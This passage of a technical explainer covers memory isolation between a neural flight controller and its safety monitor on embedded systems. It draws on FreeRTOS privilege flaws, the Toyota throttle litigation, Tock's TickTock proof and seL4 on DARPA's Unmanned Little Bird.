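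Even firmware with an MPU may not withstand an attacker, as Zhou and colleagues showed on the MPU version of FreeRTOS. When an unprivileged task needed the kernel, a wrapper function raised the task's privilege, called the kernel and lowered the privilege again. The researchers used a stack overflow to replace a task's return address with the address of the function that raises privilege. The task then returned to that function and stayed privileged, with access to all memory. Amazon, which maintains FreeRTOS, patched the flaw in November 2021. The unpatched version could still have blocked many accidental writes.

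### Toyota's throttle and the NASA investigation

The Toyota dispute concerned whether software could guard a task while depending on the same memory as that task, though it involved no machine learning. From the 2002 model year, the Toyota Camry had no mechanical link between the accelerator pedal and the throttle valve, which controls how much air enters the engine. Sensors measured the pedal's position, and a computer opened or closed the valve with a motor.

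Some drivers reported that their cars had accelerated without their input. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, asked NASA whether the electronics could be the cause. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) focused on the 2005 Camry.

The throttle computer had a watchdog timer and two processors that checked each other through regular signals. It also had five fail-safe modes, ranging from limited pedal control to engine shutdown. For example, if one of the two pedal sensors failed, the computer limited the throttle opening to about 18 degrees. If either sensor indicated a released pedal, a separate function cut fuel to hold the engine below 2,500 revolutions per minute. The software kept multiple copies of its throttle control variables to protect against corrupted memory.

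NASA's engineers had full access to the design and examined more than 280,000 lines of code with several automated tools. They also tested six cars whose owners had complained. They found no software defect that would by itself cause unintended acceleration, and no car that repeatedly opened its throttle wide on its own.

The engineers described a hypothetical software failure. The main processor would have to open the throttle by more than 5 degrees with the pedal released, keep fuel and ignition working normally, escape detection by the monitoring system and leave no fault code. They found no path through the code to such a failure. They concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings, but warned that their lack of proof did not mean such a failure "could not occur".

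### The testimony on task death

In 2007 Jean Bookout, 76, left an Oklahoma freeway in a 2005 Camry, sped down the exit ramp and crashed. She was seriously injured, and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. Bookout and Schwarz's family sued Toyota, and the case went to trial in October 2013. Claims Journal (2013) reported that Toyota had recalled other cars over floor mats and sticking pedals, but not Bookout's, and had won both injury cases that had reached a verdict since those recalls.

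Michael Barr, a software engineer who had examined the throttle code for the plaintiffs, told the jury that software was to blame. The main processor ran 24 tasks, and the operating system kept a record in memory of which ones should run. Barr theorized that corrupting a single bit in this record could permanently stop one task while the others continued, which he called task death. The throttle might then stay at the last angle the dead task had requested.

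Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a consultancy that followed the trial, described Barr's argument about one task, which the court called Task X to protect Toyota's code. Barr nicknamed it the "kitchen-sink" task because it handled so much, including throttle control and cruise control. He said it also contained many of the main processor's fail-safes. If the task died, the processor would therefore lose both the throttle controller and much of the software meant to catch a throttle fault.

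Barr also testified that the processor had no memory protection to stop a stack overflow from corrupting other data, and that the operating system's own records had no backup copies. He said the 2005 Camry also lacked the error-correcting memory that NASA had listed among the car's safeguards. His testimony weakened NASA's reassurance about memory corruption but did not show that any had happened.

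Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, criticised the software for having more than 10,000 global variables, which code anywhere in the program can change. "Five, ten, okay, fine. 10,000, no, we're done," he testified. Koopman and Barr also faulted Toyota for not checking the source code of the second processor, which Denso supplied.

An MPU would have solved only part of the problem that Barr described. If the operating system had been in privileged memory and the tasks outside it, the MPU could have blocked a task's stray write to the record of running tasks, but it would not have prevented a hardware fault from flipping a bit there. If Task X had stopped for any other reason, its fail-safes would still have stopped with it. The fail-safes needed a separate task with its own memory, as well as a protection boundary.

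### The verdict and the missing proof

Toyota denied that its electronics had caused the crash and argued that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal. Middleboro Review's *Embedded Expert* (2013) reported that Barr rejected this explanation and considered the death of Task X more likely than not the cause. The jury found against Toyota and awarded $3 million in damages. Toyota disagreed with the verdict but settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages.

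The plaintiffs' experts argued for a software cause but did not demonstrate one in Bookout's car. Barr presented a test in which deliberately killing a task left a car accelerating for about 30 seconds, to more than 90 miles per hour, and no fail-safe activated. The test supported his account of what would happen after a task died, but not the claim that one had died in 2007. Direct evidence would have been hard to obtain because the 2005 Camry's event recorder stored no data from before a crash and, as NASA had noted, the car could not record the state of its software.

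## Tock: memory protection units and a machine-checked proof

Tock is an open-source operating system for microcontrollers. It runs every application in unprivileged mode and restricts its memory access with a memory protection unit (MPU), a combination that hardly any of the surveyed firmware used. In 2025 researchers published a machine-checked proof that a modified version of Tock keeps each application inside its own memory. While working on the proof, they found seven bugs in the original, six of which broke the isolation.

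### How an MPU checks memory accesses

Each region in an MPU's list has a number, a start address, a size and a set of permissions. On Arm's Cortex-M chips, privileged and unprivileged code can have different permissions for the same region, according to STMicroelectronics' *Introduction to memory protection unit management on STM32 MCUs* (2025). For example, the kernel might be able to write to a region that applications can only read. Another setting stops the processor from executing a region's contents as code, so an attacker who fills the tensor arena with machine instructions cannot run them there.

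The learned component and the safety monitor need different lists, but the MPU holds only one at a time. The kernel therefore keeps a list for each and swaps them when it switches between the two. In *TickTock*, Rindisbacher, Johnson and colleagues (2025) describe how Tock does this for its processes, as it calls isolated applications. For a learned component, the steps would be:

1. An interrupt, such as a timer tick, returns control to the kernel, which runs in privileged mode with the MPU off.
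2. The kernel loads the learned component's regions into the MPU. They let it read and execute its own code, and read and write its own stack, data and heap.
3. The kernel turns the MPU on, switches the processor to unprivileged mode and jumps to the learned component's code.
4. If the learned component tries an access that no region permits, the processor blocks it and jumps to a fault handler in the kernel, which can stop or restart the process.

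Loading the regions took about 91 processor cycles on average in the researchers' measurements. Tock's driver skips this step if the kernel is returning to the process that ran last.

The learned component cannot make itself privileged. On a Cortex-M4, only privileged software can write to the register that sets the privilege level (Texas Instruments, 2022).

### Fitting a 50-kilobyte tensor arena into a region

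The MPU cannot always match a region to the memory a program needs. On chips with Arm's older Armv7-M design, such as the Cortex-M4 and M7, a region's size must be a power of two and its starting address must be a multiple of that size. The same rule wastes memory in NuttX's protected build. The smallest region is 32 bytes. Microchip's *ADDR Field* gives the example of a 64-kilobyte region, which must start at a multiple of 64 kilobytes. Regions of 256 bytes or more consist of eight equal subregions, which the kernel can disable individually. According to Microchip's *Subregions*, accessing a disabled subregion causes a fault unless another region covers the same address.

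Suppose a learned component has a tensor arena of 50 kilobytes (KB):

- Smallest region that can hold it: 64 KB.
- Size of each subregion: 64 ÷ 8 = 8 KB.
- Subregions needed: 50 ÷ 8 = 6.25, so 7.
- Memory the learned component can access: 7 × 8 = 56 KB.
- Excess access: 56 − 50 = 6 KB.

An arithmetic routine that runs past the end of the arena can overwrite these 6 KB before the MPU stops it. If the linker has put the monitor's tilt limit there, the MPU does not protect it. The limit would be safe in the disabled eighth subregion, directly after the 6 KB.

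The simplest remedy is to leave the 6 KB unused. An engineer can also get an exact fit by enabling only six subregions, which cover 48 KB, and adding a separate 2 KB region for the rest. But this uses a second region, and the Cortex-M3 and M4 have only eight, while the M7 has 8 or 16. The alignment rule is also awkward on small chips. When Levy, Campbell and colleagues (2017) introduced Tock, they noted that many low-power systems had 64 KB of RAM or less, so a single 64 KB region could span all of it.

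Arm's newer Armv8-M design, used in the Cortex-M33 and M55, removes most of this difficulty. The kernel sets a region's first and last addresses directly, in steps of 32 bytes, as documented in Keil's *CMSIS-Core (Cortex-M) Version 5.3.0*. The arena's 51,200 bytes are 1,600 × 32, so the region has no excess. These chips have no subregions, and their regions may not overlap.

### Protection against the kernel: RISC-V and TrustZone-M

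An ordinary MPU does little to restrain a faulty kernel, which can change the list or turn the unit off. RISC-V chips have a similar mechanism called physical memory protection, which is more flexible about where regions start and how large they are. It can also lock entries, and according to a note in Tock's source repository, a locked entry applies to the kernel as well as to applications. An engineer could use a locked entry to keep even the kernel from overwriting the monitor's code, but the kernel cannot rearrange locked entries while the device runs. According to the same note, the list also needs a final entry that denies applications everything earlier entries have not allowed.

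TrustZone-M, an option on Armv8-M chips, divides the chip into a secure and a non-secure part, each with its own MPU settings. Secure code can change both sets of settings, while non-secure code can change only its own. If the monitor and the fallback controller were in the secure part, memory errors in the kernel that runs the learned component could not directly reach them. However, the two parts still have to communicate, and a mistake in the secure code that handles requests can let non-secure software damage secure memory.

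TrustZone-M also makes an operating system more complicated. In *Tock on Armv8-M architecture + Wi-Fi*, Jipa and Nita presented a version of Tock for the Raspberry Pi Pico 2, a small board with two Cortex-M33 cores. According to the Tock project's summary of a talk on the port, the developers had to change the code that switches between processes and handles interrupts.

### Processes, capsules and a small trusted core

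Tock began ten years ago as a research project for networks of sensors in cities. Schuermann, Campbell and colleagues (2025) report in *Tock* that the system now runs on tens of millions of devices. Most of its users outside universities run it on security chips, which store keys and check a computer's software when the computer starts up.

Tock has three layers. Applications run as processes isolated by the MPU and can be written in any language. Most drivers and other extensions are capsules, which run inside the kernel in privileged mode. A small core beneath them configures the MPU, switches between processes and controls the hardware.

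Tock relies on the Rust programming language, not the MPU, to protect the kernel from capsules. Rust's compiler rejects many kinds of memory error and adds checks for others, such as writing past the end of an array. Programmers can bypass these rules in sections marked "unsafe", but capsules may not contain such sections. A capsule can therefore reach only its own data and whatever the core explicitly gives it. This isolation adds almost no overhead while the system runs, and it uses none of the MPU's regions.

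A capsule can still freeze the kernel despite the language's protections, because it runs until it gives up control and may loop forever. An unrecoverable error in a capsule can also stop the kernel. Schuermann and colleagues describe capsules as trusted only for liveness, meaning that they must let the rest of the system keep running.

Rust's guarantees also depend on the unsafe code in the core. In early versions of Tock, a process could share the same buffer with the kernel twice. A capsule then had two ways to change the same memory, but the compiler assumed it had only one. This wrong assumption can make the compiler generate faulty code even from a capsule that follows every rule. The developers fixed this by changing how the kernel represents shared buffers, so the compiler no longer makes that assumption.

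Tock's memory layout would help a safety monitor. A process's stack sits at the bottom of its memory and grows downwards, so an overflowing stack leaves the permitted region and should cause a fault. According to Barr's testimony, nothing in Toyota's throttle computer would have stopped such an overflow from corrupting other data.

The kernel also has no shared heap. When it needs to store something for a process, such as the state of a timer, it uses a part of that process's own memory called the grant region, which the process cannot access. A learned component that keeps requesting kernel services will therefore exhaust its own memory, not the monitor's.

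### Where the inference runtime and the monitor would go

If an engineer rebuilt PX4's neural flight mode on Tock, the network and its inference runtime, TensorFlow Lite Micro, would run in one process, and the monitor and fallback controller would run in another. The MPU would stop both processes from writing directly to the hardware registers that control the motors.

The learned component would put its four motor commands, 16 bytes in total, into a buffer and share it with the kernel. A capsule would copy the commands to the monitor's process. The monitor would check them, then ask the motor driver to apply either these commands or the fallback controller's. If a stray write made the MPU stop the learned component, the monitor would receive no new commands and could switch to the fallback.

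This design works only if the motor driver rejects commands from the learned component. The MPU cannot enforce that rule, as with PX4's messages, so the engineer would have to build it into the driver.

The monitor could also be a capsule, which would prevent any process from accessing its data. But an unrecoverable error in the monitor could then stop the kernel, and the fallback controller with it, so a separate process is usually safer.

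TensorFlow Lite Micro cannot go into the capsule layer because it is written in C++. The Rust compiler cannot check C or C++ code, so it treats every call to such code as unsafe, and capsules may not contain unsafe code. The ban is justified because the library would run inside the kernel with the MPU off, where the overflow from the tensor arena could reach the monitor, the kernel's records or the MPU's settings.

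An inference runtime written in Rust might not qualify either, because a third-party library can contain unsafe sections. Tock's developers originally allowed no outside code in the kernel except Rust's core library, and have since made exceptions only for some cryptography libraries. Schuermann and colleagues call trust in third-party libraries an open research problem, although researchers have used Tock to experiment with isolating C libraries inside a Rust system. A capsule that spent 93 microseconds on inference, as PX4's network does, would also block all the other capsules for that time.

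### What the TickTock proof establishes

Schuermann and colleagues acknowledge that Rust did little to prevent logic errors in Tock's memory protection code, which had many subtle bugs. Rindisbacher and colleagues built TickTock, a modified copy of Tock's kernel, to eliminate these bugs by proof.

The proof uses Flux, a tool that checks conditions attached to Rust code. For example, a programmer can declare that the end of a memory range must always be greater than its start, and Flux will reject any code that might break that condition. Flux checks the condition for every possible value, not just the values somebody tries in a test.

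The proof starts from the kernel's record of each process's memory, a block with the process's own data at the bottom and the grant region at the top. Three conditions must always hold:

- Start of the block ≤ end of the process's memory.
- End of the process's memory < start of the grant region.
- Start of the grant region ≤ end of the block.

The next part of the proof shows that the regions in the kernel's list match this record. The regions must let a process read and execute its code, and read and write its stack, data and heap, but access nothing else. The researchers then proved that the driver turns these regions into the correct bits in the MPU's registers. This step is needed because an error in a single bit could double a region's size even if the list were correct.

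For Arm chips, they also verified the code that handles interrupts and switches between processes. Much of it is in assembly language, which Flux cannot check directly, so they wrote a model of the processor in Rust. The model makes almost no assumptions about what a process does. The process may leave any values in the processor's registers and in its own memory. The kernel must still resume in privileged mode with its own stack and saved values intact, whatever the process does. The proof therefore applies to an attacker in control of the learned component as well as to accidental writes.

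TickTock covers all the Armv7-M platforms that Tock supports and three 32-bit RISC-V platforms, but not Tock's separate driver for the newer MPU in the Cortex-M33.

### The bugs that Flux exposed

Five of the seven bugs were in the code that configures the MPU, and two were in the interrupt code. One of the configuration bugs came from the same rounding that gave the 50 KB arena its excess. Tock reserved a block for the process and its grant region together, then enabled enough subregions to cover the process's share. The following sizes are invented, but they trigger the overlap that the researchers describe:

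- Process memory requested: 7,000 bytes.
- Grant region: 1,192 bytes.
- Total: 8,192 bytes, already a power of two, so Tock adds no spare room.
- Subregion size: 512 bytes.
- Subregions enabled: 7,000 ÷ 512 ≈ 13.7, so 14.
- Memory the process can access: 14 × 512 = 7,168 bytes.

The grant region starts at byte 7,000, so the process can read and change the region's first 168 bytes. Tock's developers had added a check for such an overlap, but it was insufficient. Flux could not prove that the two areas were separate, and the researchers needed many hours to work out why. The correction doubles the block to 16,384 bytes, which moves the start of the grant region to byte 15,192.

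In the original design, the kernel calculated where a process's memory ended without accounting for the hardware's rounding. TickTock first obtains the regions from the MPU driver, then places the grant region after the end that the hardware will enforce. This change also cut Flux's verification time from more than five minutes, most of it spent on one function, to 36 seconds.

Another bug resembled the size errors in ExecuTorch. When a process asked to enlarge or shrink its memory, the kernel subtracted 1 from a number of subregions that could be 0. On a 32-bit chip, subtracting 1 from 0 would wrap round to 4,294,967,295. A malicious process could choose values that got past the kernel's checks and crashed the kernel. This was the only bug that did not break isolation, but a kernel crash also stops the monitor.

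Rindisbacher and colleagues traced one of the interrupt bugs to assembly code that omitted the step that sets the processor's privilege level. They write that Tock could therefore enter a process while still in privileged mode. The process could then have bypassed the MPU. The title of the bug report they cite describes the omission differently, as a failure to set privileged mode in certain interrupt handlers. In either case, isolation could fail even if the MPU's regions were configured correctly.

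### What the proof and the isolation cost

The researchers wrote about 3,600 lines of conditions for 22,000 lines of Rust. They say that proofs of complete kernels in older interactive tools are often 10 to 100 times as long as the kernel. TickTock's proof is shorter partly because it shows only that processes stay within their memory, not that every kernel service gives the right result. Flux can check the whole project in about three minutes, so developers can repeat the proof whenever they change the code.

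The proof adds almost nothing to the running time. Switching from a process to the kernel and back took 32,740 cycles on average in TickTock and 32,640 in Tock, a difference of 0.3%. Loading the MPU took 7 cycles longer in TickTock, but some memory operations were faster. In a test of memory use, TickTock left 5.6% of a process's block unused, compared with 3.1% in Tock.

The round trip itself could be expensive for a flight controller. Suppose the drone's processor runs at 460 MHz, as PX4's does, and makes one such trip for the learned component and one for the monitor in each of 650 cycles a second:

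- Processor cycles used per second: 650 × 2 × 32,740 = 42,562,000.
- Share of processor time: 42,562,000 ÷ 460,000,000 ≈ 9.3%.

That is slightly more than PX4's neural module uses in total. The estimate is probably too high, because loading the MPU takes only about 98 of the 32,740 cycles and the measured trip involved two test applications. Potyondy and colleagues' much lower figure for Zephyr covers only the overhead of turning protection on.

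### What the proof assumes and omits

The proof relies on the researchers' descriptions of the hardware. They took the rules for the two kinds of MPU from the manufacturers' manuals, and nothing checks that the chips follow them. The model of the Arm processor, Flux itself, the Rust compiler and Rust's standard library also have to be correct.

Flux accepted 125 of the 2,581 functions without checking that their code meets the stated conditions. Most of these are less worrying than they may seem. For example, 69 are basic building blocks, many of them for handling memory addresses, and another 14 state mathematical facts that the researchers proved in a separate tool, Lean. But 14 more are unchecked because of unresolved problems in Flux, and an error in one could undermine the result.

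The proof does not cover the interrupt code for RISC-V. On those chips, a mistake in switching between processes could undo correct MPU settings, as the privilege bug did on Arm. The researchers ran the RISC-V version only in an emulator because they had difficulty obtaining RISC-V hardware that Tock supports. On a real Arm board, they compared TickTock with Tock using Tock's own test applications. Five of the 21 tests gave different outputs, which they expected because those tests print sensor readings or details of the memory layout.

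The proof does not show that the learned component gives up the processor in time for the monitor to run. It also does not cover the logic of individual drivers, so it would not rule out a motor driver that accepted commands from the wrong process.

### FreeRTOS: privilege flaws from 2021 to 2026

FreeRTOS shows how much depends on the privileged code around an MPU. Zhou and colleagues showed that a task could raise its own privilege by returning to the kernel function that raises privilege. NVD's *CVE-2021-43997* (2021) lists versions 10.2.0 to 10.4.5 as affected. It also describes a related flaw that remained in version 10.4.6. An attacker already running code in a task could jump into one of the functions that call the kernel, past the point where it raised privilege, and supply a forged stack. Version 10.5.0 fixed both flaws.

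Another weakness remained after that release. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2024-28115* (2024), versions up to 10.6.1 did not sufficiently protect against return-oriented programming, in which an attacker strings together fragments of code already on the chip. Preventing the processor from executing data does not stop this attack, because the fragments are legitimate code. Version 10.6.2 replaced the functions that tasks use to call the kernel.

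Amazon Web Services disclosed four more flaws in August 2026 in its bulletin *Issue with FreeRTOS-Kernel* (2026). The most serious involves software timers, which let a task ask the kernel to run a function later. The kernel did not fully check these requests, so an unprivileged task could send one intended only for internal use and run its own code with kernel privileges. The flaw affects versions 7.0.0 to 11.3.0, so even a device with every previous update was vulnerable if it used the MPU and software timers. In Tock, the functions a process registers run inside that process, without kernel privileges.

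Two of the other flaws affect TrustZone-M. One lets a non-secure task request a secure stack that is too small, which leads to a write outside the intended secure memory. AWS says this typically causes a crash or undefined behaviour. If the engineer had put the monitor in the secure part for extra protection, the learned component might still have been able to disable it. The fourth flaw exposes kernel memory to tasks. Version 11.3.1 fixes all four.

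On older Arm chips, MPU regions may overlap, and where they do, the permissions of the highest-numbered region apply. FreeRTOS once protected its kernel with the lowest-numbered regions, 0 to 4, so a developer could accidentally override that protection with an application's region. Aggarwal, an Amazon engineer, changed the code to give the kernel the highest numbers instead.

Even then, a misaligned address could defeat the protection. In a forum discussion, *User-defined misaligned MPU regions can override kernel-defined regions on ARM_CM3_MPU*, a developer pointed out that FreeRTOS combined a region's address and number in one register without clearing the address's lowest bits. The task's stack uses region 3, or 0011 in binary. If the stack's address is off by 4 bytes, its lowest bits are 0100, which combine with 0011 to give 0111, or region 7. The stack's settings then go into region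 7, which should protect the kernel's data. Another participant agreed that the code should clear the address's lowest bits, and the developer submitted a correction.

These mistakes are like Tock's, which also involved region arithmetic and the handling of privilege, although Tock's kernel is written in Rust and this one is in C. Rust would have caught some out-of-bounds accesses, but it would have allowed the missing check on a timer request, which is a logic error. TickTock's conditions alone would not have excluded that error either, because they do not specify which commands each service should accept.

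### What a correct configuration guarantees

If the MPU's regions are configured correctly and the privileged code has no exploitable flaw, an unprivileged learned component cannot use the processor to read or write outside its regions, even if it runs a faulty routine or an attacker's code. This protects the monitor's integrity and keeps its data confidential, but the monitor's availability still depends on the scheduler. Accelerators and other devices that access memory without going through the processor core need separate controls.

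The guarantee also covers only accesses that cross the region's boundary. The tensor arena, the learned component's stack and any model weights in RAM usually share the same writable memory. An overflow can therefore change the weights without causing a fault, and the network may then produce harmful commands that an intact monitor accepts.

Any driver that runs in privileged mode could bypass the MPU. If a camera or an accelerator needs a vendor's C driver, and the engineer puts that driver in the kernel, an overflow in it can reach the monitor as it could in PX4's flat build. Moving the driver into a process would contain the overflow, but the process would need access to the device's registers and would have to switch in and out of the kernel more often.

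The small number of regions also forces compromises. FreeRTOS uses five for its own protection, which leaves three on a chip with eight. A learned component could use one for its tensor arena, one for a read-only block holding sensor data and the monitor's limits, and one for its command buffer. No region would be left to block access to the extra 6 KB after the arena, so the engineer would have to keep that memory empty.

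## seL4 on the Unmanned Little Bird: a separation kernel under attack

seL4 is a small open-source operating system kernel for chips with a memory management unit (MMU). Its machine-checked proofs go further than TickTock's, because they describe everything the kernel's C code does and not only its memory boundaries. In 2017 Boeing flew an autonomous helicopter, the Unmanned Little Bird, with seL4 on its mission computer and hostile software running on the same processor. Professional attackers had taken over the original version within an hour. On seL4 the hostile software stayed in its partition, but one attack went through a permitted channel, and a safety monitor had to stop it.

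### Separate machines on one processor

In 1981, John Rushby proposed the separation kernel, which imitates on a single processor a set of computers connected only by cables. When each program has its own computer, an engineer can tell from the wiring which programs can influence which others. The kernel divides the processor into partitions, each of which should behave like a separate computer, and declared channels replace the cables.

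In a Simplex architecture, the learned component, the safety monitor and the fallback controller would each get their own partition. One channel would run from the learned component to the monitor and another from the monitor to the motor driver. The learned component could not command the motors directly because it would have no channel to them. It could still send a harmful command to the monitor, just as it could if the two ran on separate computers connected by a cable.

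seL4 is more general than a standard separation kernel. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018), its mechanisms can support many different security policies. An engineer gets strict separation only by configuring the kernel that way.

### Page tables and capabilities

A program on seL4 can access a page of memory only if its page tables contain an entry for that page, and only the kernel can write page tables. The kernel adds an entry when a program asks for one and has the necessary capabilities. In seL4, a capability is a record that refers to one object, such as a page of memory or a communication channel, and lists what its holder may do with it. The kernel stores these records in its own memory, so programs cannot forge or alter them. (CHERI processors enforce capabilities in hardware, which is a different mechanism.)

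In *seL4* (2026), Heiser, one of the kernel's creators, describes how authority spreads from a single program at start-up. For a drone with a neural controller, the steps would be:

1. The kernel gives the first program, the initial task, capabilities for all free memory.
2. The initial task converts some of this memory into page tables, threads, channels and frames. A frame is a piece of physical memory that holds a program's data.
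3. It maps the tensor arena's frames into the learned component's address space and the tilt limit's frames into the monitor's.
4. It gives each component capabilities for the channels it needs.

From then on, the learned component has only the authority it received. If it tries to map the frame that holds the tilt limit, the kernel rejects the call because the component has no capability for that frame.

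Pages fit a tensor arena more closely than the regions of an older memory protection unit (MPU) do. With the usual 4 KB pages, the 50 KB arena from the Tock example takes 13 pages, or 52 KB. The spare 2 KB is in the learned component's last frame, so the monitor's data cannot be there unless somebody maps that frame into both components. Paging also has no eight-region limit.

Device drivers run as unprivileged programs, so an overflow in a vendor's camera driver would stay in the driver's own memory, whereas a C driver inside Tock's kernel could reach everything. Like Tock's kernel, seL4 has no shared heap, and a component must supply the memory for any kernel object it needs.

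Components can exchange data by message or through a memory frame that both have mapped. Shared frames avoid copying, which matters for camera images. But if the monitor checks the learned component's four motor commands in a shared frame, the learned component could change them before the monitor forwards them. The monitor should copy the 16 bytes into its own memory before checking them, or receive them as a message.

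### What the proofs establish

The central proof shows that the kernel's C code behaves exactly as its specification describes, a property called functional correctness. The developers completed it on 29 July 2009, after 11 person-years of work and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C. Because of this proof, the software of an untrusted network running beside a monitor cannot crash the kernel through a kernel call, as a malicious process could in Tock.

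Klein (2009) assumed that the compiler was correct, but a separate tool now proves, for some processors, that the compiled machine code matches the C code. On those processors, a compiler bug therefore cannot remove the check that keeps the learned component out of the monitor's memory. TickTock, by contrast, relies on the Rust compiler being correct.

Further proofs show that the specification itself does not let one component overwrite another, which functional correctness alone would not guarantee. The integrity proof shows that a component can modify only the data that the access policy allows, whatever system calls it makes. A related proof shows that no component can gain more authority than the policy predicts. So even an attacker in full control of the learned component cannot change the monitor's tilt limit, either directly or by first acquiring new capabilities.

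The confidentiality proof shows that one component cannot get information about another without permission, so a hijacked network cannot read a cryptographic key from the monitor's memory. It requires a stricter configuration than the integrity proof. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, it applies between the domains of a special scheduler, not between arbitrary threads. The proof also does not cover timing, so the duration of operations might still reveal something about the monitor to the network.

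None of these proofs concerns the monitor's own code. If the monitor compares the tilt with the wrong limit, seL4 protects the wrong limit.

### The assumptions and their status in 2026

The proofs assume that the processor works as specified, so they would not hold on a chip vulnerable to Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits by rapidly accessing neighbouring memory. They also assume that the kernel's assembly code is correct, along with the code that manages the processor's caches and stored address translations. The Arm version has about 340 lines of assembly, according to the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*.

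Three further gaps remained in 2026:

- **Start-up code.** Nobody has verified the part of the kernel that runs at boot.
- **Devices.** A device that accesses memory directly can bypass the page tables. Some chips have an extra unit to restrict such devices, but no verified configuration covers it.
- **Multiple cores.** The proofs apply to a single core. Work continues on a design that runs a separate copy of the kernel on each core.

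The configuration also has to be right. A system can contain tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, and if an engineer gives the learned component a capability for the motor registers, the kernel will let that component use them. Developers therefore generate most of the configuration from a short description of the components and channels. For some configurations, the proofs also cover the program that sets up the system from such a description.

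The guarantees vary by processor. The table below combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with more recent results. Its machine-code column follows *The seL4 verification project*, a page from Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created seL4.

| Processor (example) | Functional correctness | Integrity and confidentiality | Machine code | Floating point | Virtual machines |
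|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (i.MX 6) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 32-bit Arm with virtualisation (Tegra K1) | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| 64-bit Arm (Jetson TX2) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V (HiFive) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 64-bit Intel | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |

The 64-bit Arm row matters most for neural networks, which commonly use floating-point arithmetic and often depend on Linux libraries. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that Proofcraft, a company founded by leaders of the verification work, completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm in 2026. The foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) says the proof had to deal with virtual processors and floating-point units. Their contents may stay in physical registers when the kernel switches to another program, so without proper handling the network could read the monitor's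 numbers. This is the only row with floating point, virtual machines and both security proofs, but it lacks the link to the machine code.

The unverified parts of seL4 contain bugs. The seL4 Foundation reports no functional correctness defects in verified code since 2009, but people have found defects in the multicore version, in virtualisation on Intel chips and in the boot code. Version 17.0.0, released in the second half of 2026, fixed problems in unverified configurations and in code outside the proofs. The AI company Anthropic had reported a number of them. A developer who turns on a second core or an unverified feature loses part of the evidence that seL4 is correct.

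### Why small microcontrollers cannot run seL4

Heiser describes seL4's address spaces as a thin wrapper around hardware-defined page tables. seL4 therefore cannot run on chips that lack an MMU, and so have no page tables, such as the STM32H743 on PX4's flight control board and other Cortex-M microcontrollers. An MPU could not simply replace the MMU, because the kernel's interface and proofs both deal with page tables.

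The military programme that tested seL4 used two aircraft, each with a flight computer, which kept it stable, and a mission computer, which handled communication and the camera. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that seL4 ran only on the mission computers. The quadcopter's small flight controller used eChronos, a verified operating system for chips with few resources. The helicopter's flight computer used VxWorks, a commercial system, because of that computer's hardware. A neural controller that commands motors hundreds of times a second, like PX4's, would normally run on the flight computer. If that computer is a microcontroller, as on PX4's board, an engineer would need a larger chip to run the controller on seL4.

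### The cost of a message

Separating the learned component from the monitor forces every command to cross a protection boundary. In *MCS Safety* (2026), Heiser reports how long a message takes to go from one address space to another and back on a 64-bit Intel Skylake processor, using measurements from a 2019 paper.

| Kernel | Round trip (cycles) | Above the hardware minimum of 790 |
|---|---|---|
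| seL4 | 986 | 196 (25%) |
| Fiasco.OC | 2,717 | 1,927 (244%) |
| Zircon | 8,157 | 7,367 (933%) |

The hardware minimum is the time taken by the instructions that enter and leave the kernel, which no kernel design can avoid on this processor. The last column is calculated from the measured totals.

Suppose a drone's learned component sends the monitor one message and receives a reply in each of 650 control cycles a second, and the processor runs at 1 GHz:

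- Cycles per second: 650 × 986 = 640,900.
- Share of processor time: 640,900 ÷ 1,000,000,000 ≈ 0.06%.

The overhead would be higher in a real system, because switching between components also displaces useful data from the caches. The measured kernel probably also used the fast path, a shortcut for common messages that the proof for Intel chips does not cover. But even ten times the measured overhead would be less than 1% of the processor's time.

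The larger drawback is the engineering work seL4 requires, because it comes without a file system, network software or device drivers. Heiser writes that most successful deployments so far involved either seL4's creators or companies that hired several graduates of their university. On the Little Bird project, drivers caused more debugging time and delay than anything else, according to Rockwell Collins' final report, *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017). Ready-made systems built on seL4 have since reduced this work.

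### Rebuilding the Little Bird's mission computer

The Unmanned Little Bird is a 2.1-tonne helicopter that can fly itself, although its test flights carried a safety pilot who could override the computers. It became a test aircraft for High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA began in 2012. DARPA hired a red team, professionals who attack a system to find its weaknesses. The red team exploited configuration and memory problems in third-party components of the original software, and could have crashed the helicopter or diverted it to any location.

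That software was a single application of about 87,000 lines of C++ on Linux. A fault in the camera code could reach the navigation code in the same way that a fault in PX4's neural module can reach the roll-rate controller. Boeing's engineers rebuilt it in stages:

1. They put the whole application, with its Linux system, into one virtual machine on seL4. This added no security, because everything inside could still interfere with everything else.
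2. They split the application into parts and allowed only the necessary channels between them.
3. They rewrote the critical parts to run directly on seL4, without Linux. For most of these parts they used Ivory, a language that prevents memory errors such as buffer overflows.
4. They analysed the security of the whole from the properties of the parts and the channels.

Fisher, in *DARPA's HACMS Program*, describes the result as two partitions, one for the security-critical code, including communication with the ground station and the flight computer, and one for the camera software on Linux. The helicopter's actual layout was divided slightly further. Rockwell Collins describes separate Linux virtual machines for the camera and the data recorder, with navigation and command authentication running directly on seL4.

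The engineers left the camera software mostly unchanged, partly to save effort and partly to give the red team a place to start. They had to replace the mission computer's old Pentium processor with an Intel Core i7 because seL4 needed hardware support for virtual machines.

That choice limits what we can learn about the proofs from the flights. In 2018 the proofs covered 32-bit Arm processors, and the verified Intel configuration still excludes virtual machines. The kernel on the helicopter shared its design and much of its code with the verified one, but no proof covered the configuration that flew, so the evidence that it resists attack comes from testing.

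### What the red team could reach

The red team had the source code, the design documents and the analysis results. It was also given root access (full administrator rights) in the camera's Linux system. The root access simulated an attacker who had already broken into the camera software, so the test did not depend on finding a new flaw in Linux.

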